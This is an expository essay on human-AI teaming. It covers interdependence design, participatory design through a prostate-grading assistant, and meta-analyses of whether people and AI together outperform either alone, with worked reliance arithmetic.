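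These requirements can conflict. A machine that adapts to its user's habits may become less predictable, and the user may then hesitate to adapt to it. Coordination also takes time and energy, so a machine that reported everything it did would be observable but burdensome.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a method for designing how people and robots work together. In *Coactive Design*, designers work out how the person and the machine depend on each other, then use this to determine what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. Here is a simplified interdependence table for a doctor using the murmur tool with a patient.

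| Step | Who does it | What the other can contribute | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the heart sound | The doctor | The tool can detect interference that she can't hear | Observability: a warning during the recording, while she can still move the stethoscope |
| Classify the sound | The tool | She can listen for herself, and she knows the patient's history | Observability: a clear difference between "no murmur" and "no answer". Predictability: which patients and sounds the tool handles badly |
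| Decide whether to order a scan | The doctor | The tool can show how confident it is | Predictability: confidence figures that mean the same from one patient to the next |
| Chase a missing scan result | The tool, with a reminder | She knows that the patient has cancelled | Directability: a way to stop or postpone the reminder |

A plain division of labour would contain only the first two columns, but every requirement in the last column comes from the third. For example, recording is nominally the doctor's task alone, so a designer might give the tool nothing to do until she has finished. If the recording was useless, she would then find out only after the patient had dressed.

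The designer can also use the table to ask what happens if one of the contributions disappears. If the tool stops classifying, a doctor who still listens to hearts can carry on, but the surgery needs a different backup for a colleague who has let the skill lapse. A table drawn up once for an average doctor would not show that one user may depend on the tool completely while another can do without it.

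### What the National Academies committee concluded

The National Academies committee brought much of this research together in a 2022 report on military command. It concluded that AI would be unable to work alone in many complex and unfamiliar situations for the foreseeable future. Drawing on 30 years of research, it also concluded that people have great difficulty monitoring complex automation, and that more capable AI would not remove this difficulty. The conclusion about AI's limits needs regular revision because models have improved so fast, but the one about monitoring depends on human attention, which has not changed.

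The committee saw significant value in treating a person and an AI as a team, with the person generally in authority for ethical and practical reasons. It judged that such teams would outperform people or AI working alone only if people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time.

It also warned against treating a person as an independent judge of an AI's recommendations, because the recommendations affect the person's judgement. If a doctor and a tool each err on 10% of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong on 1% of cases. If seeing the tool's answer leads the doctor to accept half of its errors, both will be wrong on 5%.

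In an older study described in the report, a synthetic teammate worked with people to control a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate in restricted natural language, but it didn't anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which caused delays. As they picked up its habits, coordination broke down across the whole team. The same research also found that a synthetic teammate could improve a team's coordination by setting a good example. That system predates today's language models, so its particular failings may not carry over, but testing fluency alone would still miss this kind of problem.

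The committee set out 57 research objectives for the next 15 years, on subjects including trust, situation awareness, transparency, bias, training and the way organisations develop AI. It found that most research on human teams had studied groups that worked together for hours, in one place and with fixed roles, while the military wanted long-lasting, dispersed teams that could reorganise. Of the gaps it identified, this one seems especially awkward for the field. It was also unclear whether lessons from human teams would apply to AI at all. The committee wanted a new language for people and AI, partly because machines still struggled with natural language, which is much less true now. It also wanted one because natural language is ambiguous, which is still the case and is why pilots and soldiers often use codes.

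Three years later, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, still listed explainability, the allocation of roles and common benchmarks among the main challenges. They also noted that an earlier review of 76 studies of people teaming with autonomous systems had found mostly laboratory work with limited application to real settings. The evidence for the human-factors view's account of how automation goes wrong is much stronger than the evidence for its advice on building teams that work.

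### What turns on the word "teammate"

Researchers who agree that design must consider the person and the machine together still disagree about whether to call the machine a teammate. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, wanted machines to work less like tools and more like teammates, and Chen and colleagues use almost the same words. Ben Shneiderman thinks the term misleads users and blurs the responsibility of the people who build and run the machines. The communication researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass also argued against treating robots as teammates. They argued that robots lack the human-like mental models and sense of self that people count on in a teammate, and that designers would do better to build on the differences between people and machines.

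The National Academies committee replies that the word "team" refers to interdependence and does not imply that every member is human. People work well in teams with dogs without anyone thinking that the dog is a person or that the handler has given up control. The committee considers animals a better comparison than human colleagues, because an AI's abilities differ so much from ours. It also advises against giving an AI human-like features.

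This answers the charge that the researchers are confused, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about users, who will not have read the definition. The committee observes that people treat even robot vacuum cleaners as if they were human, and Lee and See cite evidence that people respond socially to computers. If a hospital introduces the murmur tool as "your new colleague", some doctors may expect it to speak up when something is wrong, as a colleague would. Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the agreement that people make when they work together. They thought future machines might, at best, be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be. A researcher could test whether the label increases misplaced trust by giving two groups the same system, calling it a tool for one and a teammate for the other, and counting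 how often each group follows its wrong answers.

Some design choices hardly depend on the dispute. Both sides have reason to avoid a human face or a chatty manner, and people need to see what an AI is doing, predict it and steer it whether it is a tool or a teammate. The dispute matters more for deciding how much initiative the machine should take. Klein and colleagues want machines to help direct people's attention and to negotiate about goals. The committee goes further and suggests studying AI as a coordinator that assembles teams and swaps members in and out. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool would have good reason to object, because assigning work to people goes beyond what a tool does.

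Another choice is whether the machine should monitor its user. A good teammate notices when a colleague is struggling, and some researchers have tried to give machines this ability by taking physiological measurements. A tool with a fixed display doesn't monitor its user, but the user always knows where to look. Bainbridge had doubts about adaptive displays in 1983 because nobody knew how much operators would be confused by changes they hadn't made.

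Calling an AI tool a teammate does not settle who is responsible for what it does. Human teams also fail when nobody knows who is doing what, so a hospital still has to assign responsibility. If the murmur tool is allowed to reorder the waiting list, the hospital should name the person who will answer for patients it moves down before switching the feature on.

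## The view that users should help build the system

Human-factors researchers study operators so that designers can build machines to suit them. Advocates of user involvement want operators to share in the design work, partly because operators know things that datasets leave out. A collection of biopsy images and diagnoses won't show that a laboratory's slides often arrive crushed, that the pathologist has 40 more to read before she goes home, or how much worse one mistake is than another. People who do a job also know its exceptions and the workarounds they use when the official procedure doesn't fit.

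People who have to live with a system may also have a right to shape it, even if their involvement doesn't improve it. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) call this a normative motive for participation, and they call the hope for better results an instrumentalist one. A developer with only the instrumentalist motive can stop consulting users once she has learned what she needs. If patients have a right to a say, she has to listen to them even when they can't teach her anything about grading cancer.

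Sometimes both motives apply to the same people. Foster children know what a placement is like, and they have the most to lose from a bad one. Child welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide where to place a child. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues argue in *Which Humans* (2025) that leaving caseworkers, foster families and foster children out of the development of these systems can lead to decisions that harm the children and drive caseworkers away.

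### From trade unions to AI projects

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions that feared computers would replace workers or take the skill out of their jobs. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), the usual approach at the time treated technology as a structure that workers had to fit into. The Scandinavian researchers proposed treating it as a tool that skilled people control. They also relied on mutual learning, in which designers learn how people do the work and workers learn what the technology could do.

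Even then, users made only some of the decisions. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical division of power in which the project leader might choose the values and the team, designers made the technical decisions, and experts in the field settled questions about their own work. Ordinary users had influence mainly through trying out prototypes.

Parts of this approach have since become normal professional practice. Under ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, a team studies the users and their surroundings, specifies what they need, produces a design and evaluates it against those needs. The team returns to an earlier step if the results require it. Users take part throughout, but the standard doesn't give them the final decision. Participatory design, by contrast, aims to change who holds power. Co-design is similar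 in that it shares the creative work with users, but it usually lacks this political aim.

Participatory AI applies these ideas to systems that learn from data, where they are harder to carry out. In ordinary software, somebody writes down what the program should do, and users can object to it. Elmqvist and colleagues point out that an AI system's behaviour comes indirectly from its training data, feedback and instructions. Users who can comment only on the interface therefore have little influence over what the system does. To have more, they need some say over the data, the labels or the training goal.

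Elmqvist and colleagues, most of whom work in Denmark, also acknowledge that their tradition developed alongside strong unions, trust in government and a habit of seeking consensus. A method that depends on workers being able to refuse may be much less effective where they can't.

### What pathologists wanted to know

A system for grading prostate cancer shows what users can contribute. Pathologists examine slices of tissue and assign the cancer to a grade group, with higher numbers for more severe disease. A team at Google built an AI assistant that marks its predictions on the digital slide, where the pathologist can view or hide them.

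*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know what the model was good and bad at, what its developers had optimised it for, and what its point of view was. They compared this with asking a colleague for a second opinion, where it helps to know the colleague's standards and how they differ from their own. A pathologist can allow for a colleague's tendency to grade severely if she knows about it, but she can't learn from an overall accuracy figure whether a model grades severely or leniently.

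*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers then tried to put this information into training materials. Users needed to know whether the assistant saw the patient's history, who had labelled the training images, and whether the developers meant it to make up for common human errors. The team found that it couldn't answer some of the pathologists' questions because of how it had labelled the data and designed the model, and writing the materials led it to change the product.

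Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* because little was known about how to present AI to people without a technical background.

### How developers learn from users

Developers should observe users at work early, because this can show that the planned product is the wrong one. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, studied how clinicians decide whether to implant a mechanical heart pump. Almost none of the decision-making took place at a computer, so a tool that clinicians had to consult on a screen would probably have gone unused. The researchers instead designed one that prepares the presentation slides for the decision meeting and puts its prognosis in a corner. Observation therefore changed where and when the output appears. Before the prostate assistant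 is built, an observer would want to know whether pathologists read tissue slides on a screen, because a digital overlay doesn't help someone using a microscope.

In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult case and asks what she noticed, what else she considered and where a beginner would have gone wrong. Her answers reveal thinking that an observer can't see. Engineers can use the resulting list of cues and hard cases to decide what to label and what to test separately.

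The prostate team learned the value of such a list late, through its interviews about training materials. It had labelled its images only by grade, since that was what the model had to predict. When pathologists asked how the model handled particular kinds of difficult tissue, nobody could say. The team had put off labelling these kinds of tissue because labelling medical images takes a lot of experts' time. It added the labels after the model had stopped improving and the engineers wanted to find out where it was failing. The labels then also helped to answer the pathologists' question.

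Developers can interview users and turn what they know into a list of things the system must do. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, has published an engineering guide to human–machine teaming that includes a method for these interviews. The questions cover themes such as observability, predictability, directability and calibrated trust, so that a team can raise these themes while the design is still easy to change.

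Pathologists said they minded a missed tumour much more than a false alarm from the prostate assistant, because they would check anything it marked but might not look again at tissue it had passed over. In response, the engineers retuned the model to miss fewer tumours.

A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the model gives a patch of tissue a probability p of being cancerous, and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving the patch unmarked has an expected cost of kp, and marking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The assistant should therefore mark the patch when

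p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should mark patches with a probability of disease above 50%, but if a miss is 19 times as bad, it should mark everything above 5%. The biopsies don't show how much worse a miss is, so somebody has to decide. An engineer who never asks has usually treated the two errors as equally bad without noticing.

Users can't properly test a model until it exists, but the team needs their requirements to build it. Prototypes help with this problem. One old solution is the Wizard of Oz test, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Cai and colleagues suggest drafting the users' training materials early, as if the model were finished, and watching how a user reacts.

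Their own drafts showed that pathologists couldn't tell from standard performance figures how to work with the model. A pathologist wanted to know how likely she was to be grading too high when she thought a case was grade group 2, and how likely the model was to do the same. To answer that, the team has to compare the model's grades with both her first opinion and the correct grade. Suppose pathologists would grade 100 cases as group 2, but 30 of them are really group 1. The model correctly predicts group 1 for 25 of those 30, and wrongly predicts it for 10 of the other 70. When she thinks a case is group 2 and the model predicts group 1, the model is right in 25 cases out of 35, or 71%, which is a figure she can use but can't get from the model's overall accuracy.

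In a silent trial, the model processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. The engineers learn how well it works with the laboratory's own scanners and how many false alarms it would raise in a day. They still need pathologists to review cases where the model's answer differs from the recorded diagnosis, because either could be wrong. Based on the results, the team may change the threshold, reject poor images automatically or postpone the launch. A silent trial can't show how people would respond to the model's advice.

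Feedback after release helps the team decide what to fix, when to retrain and whether to withdraw the product. This feedback is biased, because a pathologist can report only the errors she notices, but usage logs can't replace it. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that companies judge recommender systems largely by what people click on and buy, so users can express only what the designers chose to measure. If a pathologist keeps hiding the assistant's markings, asking her is the quickest way to find out whether they are wrong or are covering something she wants to see.

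### The same project, run in two ways

The table compares development led by engineers with development that involves users, again for the prostate assistant. Many real projects fall somewhere in between.

| | Led by engineers | With users involved |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem? | The developers, who have graded biopsies and see that a model could learn from them | Developers, pathologists and patients, who may decide that the laboratory needs something else |
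| What do the labels record? | The grade that the model has to predict | The grade, and features that make a case hard, such as crushed tissue |
| What counts as an error? | Any difference from the reference grade | The same differences, weighted by the harm they do |
| What does the team measure? | The model's accuracy on held-out biopsies | That accuracy for each kind of case, and how well pathologists do with the model |
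| When is the work finished? | When the model meets its accuracy target, apart from monitoring and retraining | When the laboratory stops using it, since users help to decide on updates and withdrawal |

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI lifecycle with close to the maximum possible user involvement. Citizens would share decisions in five phases, from framing the problem to maintenance. Communities would have veto rights, and a standing committee could recommend suspending the system. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the lifecycle in practice. The 20 workshop participants who helped shape it were researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, and none were lay citizens.

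Involving users doesn't replace the engineers' tests. Pathologists can't tell by looking whether a model is wrong on 1% or 2% of cases, and they won't notice that it has memorised its training data. Their judgement matters for questions that testing can't settle, such as the value of k. The prostate team asked pathologists what they needed only after it had built part of its model, so it had to relabel data, run further evaluations and redefine the model's objectives.

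### How much say users get

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about American city planning, arranged forms of public participation as a ladder with eight rungs. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this ladder to AI. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, which aim to educate or "cure" people without giving them influence. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because those in charge can listen and then do as they like. Citizens share in decisions only from the sixth rung, partnership, upwards.

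Delgado and colleagues reduced the ladder and several similar schemes to four modes. For the prostate assistant, they might look like this:

- Consult: pathologists say which errors they mind most, and the team decides what to do about it.
- Include: pathologists discuss a few possible thresholds that the engineers have prepared.
- Collaborate: pathologists and engineers draw up candidate designs together.
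- Own: pathologists run the process and make the decisions, including whether to build an assistant.

They then examined 80 published AI projects whose researchers reported using participatory methods, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on them. Most projects only consulted participants. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for instance its features, objective or decision thresholds. Eight let participants help shape the system's purpose. In 74 projects, the leaders chose most of the participants, and three projects kept community members involved throughout.

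No project allowed participants to reject AI as the solution. This is partly a result of the method, since a search for AI projects would miss any that had dropped AI. The method is a weaker explanation for how little contact projects had with participants. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. Others blamed deadlines, funding and targets set by senior management.

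Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Elmqvist and colleagues report that a separate review applying Arnstein's ladder to recent projects found mostly informing and consulting. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 practitioners and ten interviews. The guidance recommends involving people to make AI more responsible, while companies do it mainly for commercial reasons. *The urban right to AI* (2026) placed many participatory initiatives, including user surveys and one-off consultations, in the tokenistic middle of the ladder. Participation went somewhat deeper in *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of 59 studies that explored imagined futures of technology, though sharing decisions is easier without a product to release. Of those studies, 21 consulted people and 17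 collaborated with them.

Users on a low rung can still have substantial influence. The pathologists changed the prostate model's labels and its objective, which gave them more influence than participants had in most of Delgado's projects. But the team still decided when to act, and the pathologists' request for information about difficult tissue waited until the engineers had their own reason to collect it. This level of influence may be enough for someone who only wants a better product, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks users have a right to decide.

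### Unpaid work and display

The best-known criticism of participatory AI comes from Mona Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, give examples of each. Training a company's model on users' data without consent or payment is participation as work, and a one-off focus group is participation as consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether to build the model at all. Sloane and colleagues also warn of "participation washing", which *ONION* (2025) describes as superficial involvement that serves legal or public relations purposes.

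These criticisms apply to workplaces too. A pathologist who labels difficult slides does skilled work that makes somebody else's product more valuable. She may also be helping to reduce demand for pathologists, which is close to what the Scandinavian unions feared.

Payment addresses part of this, if it covers the real costs of taking part. A participant in Mushkani's workshops said that monthly meetings were possible only if the budget paid for childcare and travel. Payment doesn't protect anyone's job, though, so workers also need an agreement with their employer about how it will use the system. To remedy empty consultation, *The urban right to AI* favours enforceable powers, such as rights to audit a system, to contest its decisions and to have it paused under agreed conditions. Developers could also take the simpler step of publishing what users asked for and what happened to each request,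 which would make it easy to spot a consultation that changed nothing.

### Which users are heard

Users disagree with one another, and those who take part may not represent the rest. Delgado and colleagues found that 47 of the 80 project leaders chose participants based on assumptions about their backgrounds, recruiting whoever was convenient or volunteered. One interviewee regretted that the people left out were the ones the project most wanted to help. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) suggests this happens because participatory AI researchers have paid more attention to how they involve people than to whom.

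In the prostate example, pathologists preferred false alarms to missed tumours because they could correct the false alarms. But correcting them takes time, and a tired pathologist may let one through. The patient would then face the consequences. He might choose a different k from the pathologist's, and a hospital manager might choose yet another.

Advocates can reply that the disagreement remains when users are left out, and a developer then settles it, perhaps without knowing that it exists. They can also recruit better, as six of the 80 projects did by finding participants through established relationships with the communities concerned. This takes longer than asking acquaintances but reaches people who wouldn't volunteer. A project still needs a rule for weighing the pathologist's k against the patient's, and participants should know before they start who will make the final choice.

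### What users can't foresee

Asking people what they want from a technology works badly if they don't know what it could do. For *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 American educators to design AI support for pupils exploring possible careers. The educators found it hard to imagine ways of controlling the AI beyond its familiar uses, or to break a general-purpose system into parts with separate jobs. They needed concrete materials, which the researchers refined in 15 sessions before the study began.

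People shown such materials tend to design something like the example they have just seen. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the educators for their ideas first, then showed them a five-minute video, and then gave them a diagram to rearrange. They recorded when each idea appeared, which helps to separate what the educators already wanted from what the video suggested. The study can't show whether the educators would still want their designs after a term of using them.

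People may also be wrong about their own work. The studies that followed Meehl found that clinicians' judgement was often less accurate than a formula, so an expert's belief about which exceptions matter may be wrong too. The pathologists in the prostate project did not know where they were weakest. The engineers found out by comparing the model with general pathologists. The model was especially useful for stopping these pathologists from grading group 1 cancers as group 2.

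This is a good argument against treating users' requests as a specification, but it gives little reason to exclude users. Producing advice that pathologists could use took both the engineers' measurements and the pathologists' knowledge of what they could do with those measurements. A sensible team will treat what users say about their burdens and working conditions as strong evidence, and will test what they say about their own accuracy.

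### Models built far from any workplace

Unlike the prostate assistant, a general-purpose language model has no single purpose or identifiable group of users, and its developer can't invite everyone it affects to take part. Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to involve the public in such models and concluded that these attempts face a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much communities can shape a model meant for almost everyone.

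In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model on their preferences. These raters are usually crowd workers or contractors, and they have no say in what the model is for. Anthropic went further with Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model or proposed their own. But the company kept the principles that had broad support and dropped the contested ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. Public participation may matter most on these contested questions.

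Suresh and colleagues blame the ceiling on participation partly on incentives, since companies gain little by sharing control. They also think that universal questions make poor use of what people know. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program for her own class, but when asked whether a model should prioritize respect over clarity, she has to guess at situations she may never meet.

They propose moving most participation closer to the work by adding a layer on top of the general model for each field, such as medicine, and then a layer for each particular use. For a tool that transcribes medical appointments, patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and name the risks to test for. Each clinic could then decide with its patients whether to use the tool. Elmqvist and colleagues take a similar view because they think no community process can overcome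 the cost and scale of training a general model. However, size alone need not rule out participation. They cite a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

The layered plan seems right about where users can contribute most, but its examples are hypothetical and the developer still controls the general model. Suresh and colleagues accept that an adapted model inherits the general model's flaws. The developer also decides when to replace the general model. A clinic that had fitted a transcription tool to its patients' accents would have to test it again each time, and the patients who helped build the tool would have no say in the timing.

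## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

An AI tool can make its users more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the tool alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases alone, and in 75% with a tool that is right in 80% alone. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the tool than without it. Synergy would require the two together to do better than either alone, which here means being right in more than 80% of cases.

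The comparison that matters depends on the hospital's alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the tool helps her. If the tool could decide by itself, the hospital also needs a reason to keep the doctor involved, such as synergy.

### Two rates that decide the result

Suppose a doctor and a tool judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and she answers each one before seeing the tool's answer.

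| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

The doctor gets 70 right and the tool 80. If a shared answer always stands, they get 56 cases right and 6 wrong whatever else happens, so the result depends on the 38 cases where they disagree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for such cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was first right and the AI wrong. The number of correct answers is then

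56 + 14 × RSR + 24 × RAIR

With an RSR of 0.5 and a RAIR of 0.7, the team gets 79.8 cases right on average, many more than the doctor alone and slightly fewer than the tool alone. If her RSR rises to 0.6, the team gets 81.2 right and achieves synergy. It could get at most 94.

Augmentation requires no judgement about the advice at all. If the doctor settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, both rates are 0.5 and the team gets 75, five more than she gets alone. To beat the tool, she has to rescue more cases by keeping her own answer than she spoils by keeping it:

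14 × RSR > 24 × (1 − RAIR)

She must therefore be more than 1.7 times as likely to keep her answer when it is right as when it is wrong. A better tool increases the ratio she needs, as it does for anyone who reviews a model's answers.

The two rates have practical drawbacks. When the AI is accurate, there are few cases from which to estimate RSR. Asking people to commit to an answer first may also change how they treat the advice, which is the behaviour being measured. Researchers haven't settled on one approach, and Raees and Papangelis found three common ways of conceptualising reliance in recent work.

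### What the experiments found on average

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most used non-generative AI.

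Hedges' g allows comparison of results from experiments with different scoring systems. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. On this scale, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 6.4 points above the person alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

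In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code papers on generative AI. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, also included a test of the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

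Two nearly separate sets of studies therefore show effects in the same direction, although the same team analysed both with similar methods. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because it shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the earlier review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The gains over people alone may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains in both reviews, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The update also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

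Results differed widely between experiments. I², the percentage of the variation in results that does not come from sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy in the first review and 93.8% in the second. A hospital can therefore learn very little about its own tool from an average of −0.35.

Mistakes by the AI agents could also have distorted the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an AI from a different model family checked its own sample of 30 at each. This AI agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted results. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance of containing no such mistakes even if one paper in ten had one. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks a sanity check and want larger,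 independent ones.

### What goes with better results

Both reviews looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. The clearest moderator in the 2024 review was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One study in the first review shows the contrast well because its researchers varied the task but used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

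| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But people may simply favour their own answers. Suppose the doctor in the worked example has an RSR of 0.8 and a RAIR of 0.4. The team gets 76.8 cases right, fewer than the tool's 80 alone. If their accuracies were swapped, she would get 80 right alone and the tool 70. With the same habits, the team would then get 80.8 right and achieve synergy, although she would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

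The type of task also mattered in the 2024 data. Human–AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as producing text or images. The gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. However, task type is hard to separate from relative skill, because in the 2026 data AI clearly outperformed people on decisions, while the two were about equal on creative tasks.

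In the 2026 results, dividing the work, for instance by giving the person and the AI different parts of a task, was associated with larger augmentation and better results on synergy. Only three experiments in the first review had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so made a difference.

Explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger augmentation in 2026. The 2026 result doesn't necessarily mean that explanations improve people's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants correctly overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often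 will tend to raise their scores.

The 2026 moderator results are exploratory. The researchers tested the moderators separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some associations may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or more skilled participants. These results give good reason to run an experiment, but they don't show what causes synergy.

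### Why no simple rule is safe

Synergy would be hard to guarantee even if people had no biases. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered agents who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a question is yes. A fixed rule combines these probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following the most confident agent. They proved that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it essentially always follows the same agent.

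Here is an invented example with 100 patients, in which a doctor and a tool each estimate the probability that a patient is ill.

| Doctor's estimate | Tool's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The doctor and the tool are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives 50 patients an 80% chance of illness, and 40 of them are ill. She gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are ill. The same is true of the tool, and each alone is right about 70 of the 100 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, none of whom is ill. If they follow whichever estimate is more confident, they call all 20 ill and are right about only 60 patients overall. Averaging the estimates gives the same result.

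Calibration shows how often the doctor is right when she says 80%, but not how often she is right when she says 80% and the tool says 40%. A record of past disagreements would show that these patients are healthy. Using that record would raise the score to 80, ten points above what the doctor or the tool scores alone.

The theorem is about guarantees, so a simple rule may still work well in a particular hospital. Peng and colleagues find that collaboration can succeed if the agents' predictions are independent or if somebody has learned how their errors are related. Nobody can assume that a doctor and a tool are independent, since they may find the same cases hard, so records of past cases are especially valuable. The theorem also makes an exception for an agent who is completely certain. For example, a tool could make the decisions while the doctor overruled only obvious mistakes, such as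 a recording from the wrong patient. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that probability may change once she knows the tool disagrees. The theorem also doesn't cover a doctor examining the patient again, which gives her information that a rule based only on the two probabilities can't use.

Even when people and AI make different mistakes, it can be hard to combine their answers in a way that improves accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared several rules for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. On one set of 717 items, the better AI scored 53.4% alone, and none of the rules beat it. A rule that always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored 70.4%.

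### What has to happen when they disagree

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives two conditions for synergy without assuming a particular rule for reaching the final decision. Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic correction means that when it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong. If the final decision always keeps the answers on which the person and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because algorithmic correction then follows.

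In the worked example, human correction means satisfying the inequality given earlier. The doctor with an RSR of 0.5 and a RAIR of 0.7 narrowly fails to satisfy it, because she keeps 7 right answers and 7.2 wrong ones.

The researchers applied their conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The last two columns of this table come from the counts they published.

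| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
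| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Synergy occurred in the last three studies, the only ones where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They warn that users may come to rely on it too much.

Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians were too reluctant to change their minds. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. If the radiologists in the MRI study had accepted a third of the AI's corrections and done everything else the same, they would have slightly outperformed it. People may still defer too much to a strong AI in other settings,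 but these four studies are poor evidence for that. Designers who try to make people more sceptical of AI advice could make them even less willing to accept correct advice.

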